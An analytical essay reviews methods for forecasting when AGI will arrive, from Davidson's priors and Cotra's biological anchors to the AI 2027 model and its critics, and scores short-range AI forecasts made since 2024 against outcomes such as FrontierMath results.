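The long record of failure lowers the estimated chance of AGI surprisingly little. If the yearly chance starts at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5 percent therefore can't justify that estimate by pointing to the failures. In this framework, they must think that even in 1956 it would have been reasonable to expect AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

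### Years, researchers or computing power

Davidson also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems, rather than as a year. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials and the probability went up.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
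|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each definition an initial weight of 30 percent and kept 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036, and he expected other people using the framework to get different results.

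The choice of trial depends on a belief about what causes progress, although Davidson calls this an outside view. Counting computing power instead of years makes sense only if computing power drives progress, and we can't tell from the reference classes whether it does. That one choice raises the central estimate from 4 to 15 percent.

A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of Davidson's report, objected that there was never a clear "first trial" with a sensible probability, and that this made the method useless. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to describe uncertainty about how much total effort AGI will take. A forecaster could state that uncertainty directly and get much the same result without defining a first trial, but would still have to choose the numbers.

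The method also doesn't account for gains in what AI can do. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been six more failed years, and the calendar version with a first-year chance of 1/300 will give a chance of 10/379, or 2.6 percent, for the remaining ten years. It would give the same answer if AI had made no progress since 2020. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, and there is now so much other evidence that the starting point matters less.

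### How much computing a brain needs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, also for Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a reference point to estimate how much computation it would take to train a comparable AI system. It also estimated how much computation developers would be able to afford each year. Because better algorithms achieve more with the same computation, Cotra counted algorithmic progress as extra computation, and the total is called effective compute. The report forecast that AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution would arrive when the available effective compute reached the requirement, with a median date of about 2050.

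The requirement is the hardest part to estimate. Cotra's anchors ranged from the computation one brain does while growing up, roughly 10²⁴ operations, to that of all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run has an effective compute of 10²⁶, and that this grows tenfold every two years. A requirement of 10³² is then 12 years away, and one a hundred times larger is 16 years away. If effective compute grows tenfold every year instead, the waits are 6 and 8 years. An error in the growth rate can therefore change the date as much as a very large error in the requirement.

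Davidson later built a related model that combined a brain-based estimate of the computing power AGI would need with a model of how AI would speed up AI research. With his settings, it gave AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and Davidson's model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

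The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, has given it even odds by 2028. But the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates haven't arrived yet, so the claim of a good record is a judgment that their forecasts look more plausible now than most others from that time.

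### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within a year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model behind the scenario's opening date. The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

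Their simpler method extends a trend measured by the testing group METR. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds how long a task can take them before an AI system's success rate drops below a given level. This length is the system's time horizon. In early 2025, the best public model had an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes.

Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years on METR's type of task. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 80,000 times longer than 15 minutes, or about 16.3 doublings. He and Jurkovic estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. At that rate, the doublings would take 73 months and end in spring 2031. Lifland thought it equally likely that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the last, in which case they would take 37 months and end in spring 2028.

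The model then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release. It also assumes that AI will speed up AI research in the meantime. With Lifland's median inputs, this moves the dates to September 2028 for steady doubling and January 2027 for accelerating doubling. The speed-up brings the steady-doubling date forward by almost three years, but hardly anyone had measured it in early 2025.

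The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores and expected them to approach the maximum in 2026. They then listed what a system with near-maximum scores still could not do, such as handling very large programs or working without automatic feedback, and estimated how many months of progress each gap would take to close. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same method.

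| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After allowing for factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland's median gaps total about 43 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and FutureSearch's total about 75. The two forecasts differed most on the gap for working without feedback, which Lifland put at six months and FutureSearch at 18. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, an account of FutureSearch's forecast, warns that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

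One objection in *Comments on AI 2027* was that the method had a poor record, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and discover new gaps once the old ones close. This is an outside-view argument against an inside-view model, and its reference class is earlier attempts of the same sort. Someone replied that people had once thought a chess program would need general intelligence, but that most earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from AGI than RE-Bench was.

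The scenario's date was earlier than most of its authors' medians. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. The whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. A distribution with a long tail of later dates can peak in 2027 and have a median in 2030, so readers who took the scenario's date as a median would have overestimated the team's confidence in an early arrival.

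### A physicist's critique

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10 percent less time, even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45

So before other adjustments, the curve reaches any threshold within 45 months, whatever the starting point. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still 2026, and the median was 2035.

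The 10 percent figure therefore largely determines the date, yet the original model included no uncertainty about it and little justification for it. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might take less new skill than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for language models, which have seen many more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that companies now release models sooner after training. titotal pointed out that these shorter delays would make progress look faster than it was, which is a reason to expect slower growth.

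Lifland agreed to remove the argument about release dates. He also accepted that a graph the team had posted online misrepresented the model's typical path, and that the gaps method might be better without RE-Bench. An updated version of the model allowed for uncertainty in the 10 percent figure, and his model medians moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. He still thought the model was the "least bad" model of AI timelines.

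The AI Futures Project uses a curve that goes to infinity because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have a time horizon with no upper limit. If AI eventually reaches that point, the trend must shoot up at some time. This justifies some kind of accelerating curve, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that the curve will reach infinity in 45 months rather than 45 years.

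According to *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons or a good fit to data before anyone based decisions on a model. One reader reasonably asked which better model people should use instead. A forecaster without one can still widen the range of dates, as Lifland had done by moving his overall median to 2030.

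Later work supported titotal's view that the structure was fragile. The AI Futures Project rebuilt the model in December 2025, and with Lifland's median inputs the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a smaller estimated speed-up from AI doing research. By mistake, the old model did not account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. It also had a coding error that exaggerated the speed-up. Halfway to a superhuman coder, for example, modeled progress could be 3.1 times as fast as without AI, when the intended figure was 1.9. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power needed to run experiments added about another. New estimates of other inputs, including the time-horizon trend, added the last year. The team said that fixing the model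 had changed its views more than new evidence had.

### What "outside view" has come to mean

*Taboo “Outside View”* lists things Kokotajlo had heard people call the outside view and things he had heard them call the inside view. Cotra's report appears on both lists. The outside list also includes reference classes, trend extrapolation, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, trusting surveys of experts, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. The inside list also includes detailed causal models and trusting a few people one respects. Kokotajlo roughly estimated that only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

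Kokotajlo had recommended the outside view two years earlier, but he now thought that other techniques were getting credit for the success of reference classes in Tetlock's research. For example, someone might say "people here are biased toward early dates, so I'll move mine later" and call this the outside view. But the size of the correction comes from intuition, and the person may have ignored biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo also rejected the argument that people must use the outside view for AGI because nobody has seen AGI arrive. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work well if there were a record of past arrivals.

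Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, replied that most items on the outside list were the kind of statistical reasoning Tetlock had studied. Even doubting strange claims can be statistical. If a stranger hands out a flyer saying the government is hiding a quantum cure for cancer, most people reject it without thinking about physics, because almost all such flyers are wrong. Garfinkel admitted that Tetlock's forecasters probably never used that reference class. But he thought the research should still make people suspicious of their own long causal arguments, which are tempting because they look clever and are more satisfying to make.

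His main example was a claim he had often heard a few years earlier, that AI systems had about the intelligence of an insect and ran on about as much computing power as an insect's brain. The implication was that human-level computing should produce human-level intelligence, perhaps quite soon. Garfinkel noticed that people had said this before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that computers had reached roughly insect-level intelligence in the 1970s, Moravec had called the AI of his own day insect-like, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had built a research programme in the 1990s on going from insects to humans. Clever people apparently get this impression easily, so having it again is weak evidence that it is correct.

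Another commenter thought Bostrom's remark was probably a joke. The commenter also thought the idea behind it, that early AI failed because computers were too small, looked very good in hindsight. Garfinkel accepted that careful comparisons between AI systems and real insects would make the earlier cases less relevant. His reference class gave good reason to doubt the comparison with insects, but it was a poor guide to whether more computing power would bring more intelligence, because people who were wrong about insects could still be roughly right about computers.

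The Good Judgment Project's evidence supports Kokotajlo's narrower point, because it concerns comparison classes, and nobody tested whether distrusting strange ideas helps. The evidence also counts less against causal reasoning than Garfinkel's reply implies, because scenario training, which taught people to look for causes, also improved accuracy.

Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay wanted to keep the terms "outside view" and "inside view". One used "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either was better. Another thought it was enough to ask people what they meant. People discussing AI forecasts should probably at least ask, because Davidson's 8 percent and a vague feeling that AGI is far off could both be called the outside view, but only Davidson's estimate comes with assumptions that someone else can change.

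### Forecasts that mix the methods

In the December 2025 update, Kokotajlo still avoided the old terms. He called the new model "gearsy", meaning that it describes how the parts work, and said some people would call it "inside-viewy". He thinks people should use such a model only after asking simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible and whether serious experts expect it. He also gives some weight to his intuition and to extrapolating revenue. AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year. If it kept growing 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

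Lifland moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because earlier models contained mistakes that nobody noticed until later. He based this correction on past experience, but with very few cases, and chose its size by intuition.

Some of the inputs changed quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reason for the change was a faster trend in METR's data. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

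Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to rely less on this uncertain threshold by using coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. In the simplest version of their forecast, uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Rising from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Time horizons and revenue gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging.

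Three months later, new evidence moved the forecasts anyway. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. They now all expected AI that could replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027. The December 2025 revision had moved the dates later largely by reducing the modeled effect of AI on research, and METR's estimate suggested that the new model understated that effect.

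Several simple extrapolations in the November update also give dates of 2027 or 2028, but they aren't independent confirmation. Most depend on recent data about AI's effect on research, much of it from Anthropic, so if METR or Anthropic's staff have overestimated that effect, several of these dates are too early.

### Patel's mathematics and Erdil's doubt

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change that month. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's estimate too, and he worked on parts of the essay with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, so his forecast isn't fully independent of that team's.

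Mathematics influenced Patel most. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Patel concedes that AI has been much better at proving things than at finding new questions or theories. He argues that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Much of AI research consists of persistently trying combinations of known ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which a researcher friend thinks people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas.

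Patel's argument combines an analogy with a claim about mechanisms. The analogy rests on one case, mathematics, and holds only if AI research also consists largely of well-defined problems with answers that are easy to check. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, while finding out whether a new training method works on a large model takes a lot. The AI Futures Project's December revision added about a year to its forecast for this reason alone. However, METR's estimate is direct evidence, independent of the analogy, that AI is already speeding up research.

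In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls arguing for a year and a half that AI's limited ability to learn on the job made it less useful. He still thinks this keeps current systems from automating most office work, but he now believes that AI could automate AI research first, despite this weakness.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, fast enough to make roughly ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20 percent chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Both reason about mechanisms, so the outside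 view doesn't explain the gap between them.

Erdil's longer forecasts have also drawn on history. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, discusses the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. By analogy, very intelligent AI would be only one of many things needed to transform the economy. If that is right, AI could do all of an AI company's research years before it does everyone's job. Patel's forecast of 2030 and Erdil's of 2040 may therefore differ partly because they are forecasts of different things, since matching the best experts in every field is a lower bar than automating all work.

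### What can be scored

Nobody can score the main forecasts yet, and each will eventually provide only one outcome to score. Davidson's low and high estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 1 and 18 percent. If AGI arrives by then, the high estimate will have given that outcome 18 times the probability that the low one did. If AGI doesn't arrive, the low estimate will have given that outcome only 1.2 times the probability that the high one did, so another ten years without AGI would hardly help anyone choose between them.

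Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts can be checked sooner. Erdil gives roughly a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50 percent, an observer who started with no preference between the two forecasts should be about 71 percent confident that Kokotajlo's was better if it happens, and about 62 percent confident that Erdil's was better if it doesn't.

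Intermediate forecasts provide more evidence. The AI Futures Project's models gave a testable forecast of the speed-up in November 2026, and assigned a probability of less than 4 percent to what METR's estimate implied. That estimate is itself uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI 2027* also made many measurable predictions about 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on them was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to 75 percent. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

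Even forecasts of a measured trend can become hard to score. In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that any AI would have at the end of the year, meaning the length of tasks it completes half the time. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because recent growth looked faster. By March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But METR had so few tasks of that length that the 95 percent interval for this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes nearly all the values she had thought likely for December.

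A model that gets intermediate questions right could still be wrong about AGI. For example, a forecaster could predict time horizons correctly but misjudge which time horizon is enough to replace engineers. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies do, a late arrival will be only weak evidence that those dates were too early.

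## Forecasts of AI made since 2024 and how they have fared

Since 2024, several groups have forecast AI developments only a year or two ahead, and many of their questions now have answers, unlike the question of when AGI will arrive. The questions cover benchmark scores, dangerous AI abilities, AI companies' revenue, public opinion and research mathematics.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its newsletter readers and its followers on X to forecast what AI would do in 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, counted 421 forecasters. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad,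 such as human extinction. The group was worried about AI and expected unusually fast progress, so its results don't show how well AI experts in general would have done.

The last column of the table gives the actual change divided by the change the median forecaster expected. A figure above 1 means the median forecaster expected too little change.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected change |
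|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench, hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
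| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

Epoch AI called the benchmark forecasts mostly right. That is fair for the five forecasts taken together, because the errors went in both directions, but only those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were close. The forecasts were still much better than those of 2022, when both superforecasters and experts badly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU. Part of the improvement probably comes from who answered, since people who expect human-level AI by 2030 might well have given higher forecasts in 2022 too.

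The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. About a third of the forecasters answered before the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. When they answered, the best FrontierMath score was 2 percent, so the median FrontierMath forecast of 40 percent combines forecasts made with very different information.

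Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised all three of the ratings on which they could be scored. The forecasters had put the chance of an increase at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score on the three was 0.52, about what they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

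The weapons rating could rise if a model helped an expert develop a truly novel threat, or if it gave someone with basic training enough help to create a weapon. Many forecasters thought both unlikely. Epoch AI thinks they were right about the first, but GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second standard.

### Trends, S-curves and revenue

Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI's analysis doesn't link the explanations to the rankings. It therefore can't show whether the best forecasters relied on trends, base rates or mechanisms, though there are some clues on individual questions.

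Extrapolating past gains worked well on RE-Bench. People who forecast a score between 0.9 and 1.2, the range that the result fell in, tended to use this method. Those who forecast higher scores usually gave a mechanism, such as companies training their models for such tasks or the quick feedback the tasks provide. Some forecast scores above 1.82, the highest possible according to the survey's background notes. On Cybench, people whose forecasts were too low often ignored the trend and said only that the benchmark looked hard. Others expected companies to withhold high scores because these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

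Many forecasters relied on a base rate and overestimated the best score on SWE-bench, expecting about 90 percent when it was 81. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, and once they reach the steep part, they usually approach the maximum quickly. Epoch AI found the forecasters' reasoning sensible and couldn't fully explain the shortfall. Faulty questions probably aren't the reason, because models had collectively solved 87 percent of the problems.

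Revenue forecasts that extrapolated past trends were far too low. Many people assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as they thought it had before. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The old figure therefore explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall, and the rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold rather than 3.4-fold.

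People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The AI Futures Project suggests that the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030, the median forecaster's date, if the good benchmark forecasts are taken naively. That inference is weak because forecasters with later dates did just as well.

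Three staff members of the AI Futures Project shared their results under their own names. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did best, relative to others, on Cybench and public attention. Their worst results came from overestimating progress on SWE-bench or RE-Bench.

Ajeya Cotra, whose report on biological anchors used the brain to estimate when AI would arrive, came third. But the ranking is based on only ten questions, and a few models determined the answers to several of them. Her forecast of AI's time horizon at the end of 2026 soon looked much too low, even though she had set it above the long-run trend.

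### *AI 2027* at 65 percent speed

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included predictions for that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded them by estimating a pace for each measure, where 1 means it changed as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, a pace of roughly a third.

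Lifland and Kokotajlo then combined the predictions within each category, such as computing power, and took the mean or median across categories. This gave between 58 and 66 percent, hence the headline figure of 65. Treating all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84, because seven of them were about computing power, which mostly grew as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want computing power to dominate the result, because their main uncertainty is what a given amount of it will achieve. Their choice is reasonable, but it makes progress look slower than equal weighting would.

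The scenario had AI fully automating coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. At 65 percent of that pace, coding automation would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which pushed the two dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

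AI sped up AI research, the process that drives the scenario, less than forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated the speed-up at the start. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the scenario. In a randomised trial, METR had found that experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later reported that AI doubled their coding speed, at the median. But research speeds up less than coding does, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

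The data on how much AI speeds up research are poor. One reader of the grading pointed out that most of them are people's impressions, and that individual reports at Anthropic ranged from a 30 percent speed-up to 700 percent. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, after the grading, the AI Futures Project estimated the actual figure at about 1.7. If that estimate is right, the speed-up, which looked slow in the grading, has nearly caught up with the forecast.

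Results on other measures were mixed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The timelines model behind the scenario doesn't use revenue, so the accuracy of the revenue forecast is little evidence for the model.

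The length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the team's posted graph, which contained an error. The typical run also predicts tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The best measured figure in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings in under eight months, so keeping pace in 2025 was weak evidence about 2026.

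Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of the scenario's descriptive predictions had held up, but they were judging their own predictions and admit that some were easy. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now think the lead is at most two months.

### A panel of 339 experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spends 90. Part of their pay depends on accuracy.

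Experts and superforecasters mostly agree, unlike in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, but they differ on some questions. Experts expect self-driving cars to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while superforecasters expect 8 percent. Superforecasters are more optimistic about drugs discovered with AI, which they expect to bring in 45 percent of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25 percent.

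The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland, a panelist who is also one of the LEAP researchers, answered a question about self-driving cars. He first checked how the question would resolve. He then compared self-driving cars with earlier technologies and decided that they were entering the steep part of the adoption curve. Their share was 0.27 percent at the end of 2024, and he forecast 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030, which is what doubling every year gives. To check these forecasts, he imagined that they had turned out wrong and asked why. For instance, an accident might bring stricter rules, or Tesla might turn its existing cars into robotaxis. He thus combined a base rate for how technologies spread with a measured trend, and used details of the case to test the result.

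The institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP's members, so outsiders can't tell which members were most accurate or how those members reasoned. But the forecasts on some LEAP questions can already be compared with events.

### FrontierMath and its answer key

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to predict the highest score any AI would reach on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, a benchmark with four tiers of difficulty. The two groups gave similar answers.

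| Deadline | Experts | Public | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% | about 50%, in the first half of 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% | same |

AI Digest used the 40.7 percent figure to settle its own question. Epoch AI hadn't yet added Tier 4 when that survey opened, so the figure should cover the same tiers. More than three-quarters of the experts had forecast a lower score. AI Digest's forecasters had predicted 40 percent about half a year earlier, perhaps partly because their survey listed the current best score as 24 percent, while LEAP's listed it as 19 percent.

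LEAP members with high forecasts pointed to earlier benchmarks such as MATH, where the best score rose from 7 percent in 2021 to 90 percent in 2024. They also argued that companies had only recently begun training models to reason at length, and that mathematics suits this training because a computer can check the answers. Members with low forecasts thought good training data was scarce, and one mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. Both groups mentioned the S-shaped curve, but they disagreed about whether the steep part was still to come, as those with high forecasts thought, or already over.

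In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 percent on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems. This doesn't answer LEAP's question, which excludes that tier, and the score comes from a corrected version of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Under LEAP's rules, if the problems change, the institute will have AI systems tested on the original set from April 2025 or, if that isn't possible, ask independent experts to settle the question.

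Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. If every error made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would score about 57 percent on the original set. The experts' forecast of 55 percent for 2027 would then look very accurate, and their forecast of 75 percent for 2030 would be impossible to reach. The true ceiling is probably higher, because an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer. In the invented benchmark question, Ruth lowered her forecast because of a faulty answer key. The same worry would have been justified here on a much larger scale.

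The 50 percent in the table combines two figures from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems in these tiers. Its GPT-5.4 Pro model solved 52 percent of those 237 problems and 42 percent of the other 53, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experts greatly underestimated AI's mathematical ability. Their median forecast for 2030 was a score of 75 percent on the easier tiers, and only 23 percent of them expected 90 percent or more by then. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in Tier 4, so it would probably solve nearly all the sound problems in the easier tiers too.

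Traders were also surprised. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market, gave a 4 percent chance in May 2026 to a score of 90 or more by the end of the year. The market's forecast had a Brier score of 1.13, worse than the 0.88 it would have had if the probability had been spread evenly over its eight ranges. But the market's rules allow an updated version of the benchmark, and traders in May didn't know that Epoch AI was about to correct so many problems. Their error therefore came partly from misjudging AI and partly from not anticipating changes to the answer key.

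### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Forecasters in LEAP estimated how likely AI was to solve or "substantially assist" in solving another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts from August and September 2025 of 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar numbers, but experts disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter putting the chance by 2030 at 50 percent or more and another quarter at 10 percent or less.

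Members with low forecasts often used a base rate of one solution in 25 years, which implies about an 18 percent chance of another in the next five years, whoever finds it. Mayland thought 25 years was too short a period, because the problems are about a century old on average. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years gives only a 4 percent chance that anyone will solve one of the remaining six within five years.

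Members with high forecasts mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. Many relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The president of the Clay institute said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a year after the LEAP survey. The base rate was a poor guide because it came entirely from a time when people worked on these problems without capable AI. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though a different company found the solution. But executives' forecasts aren't reliable either. LEAP members also recalled Elon Musk's long record of premature claims about self-driving cars.

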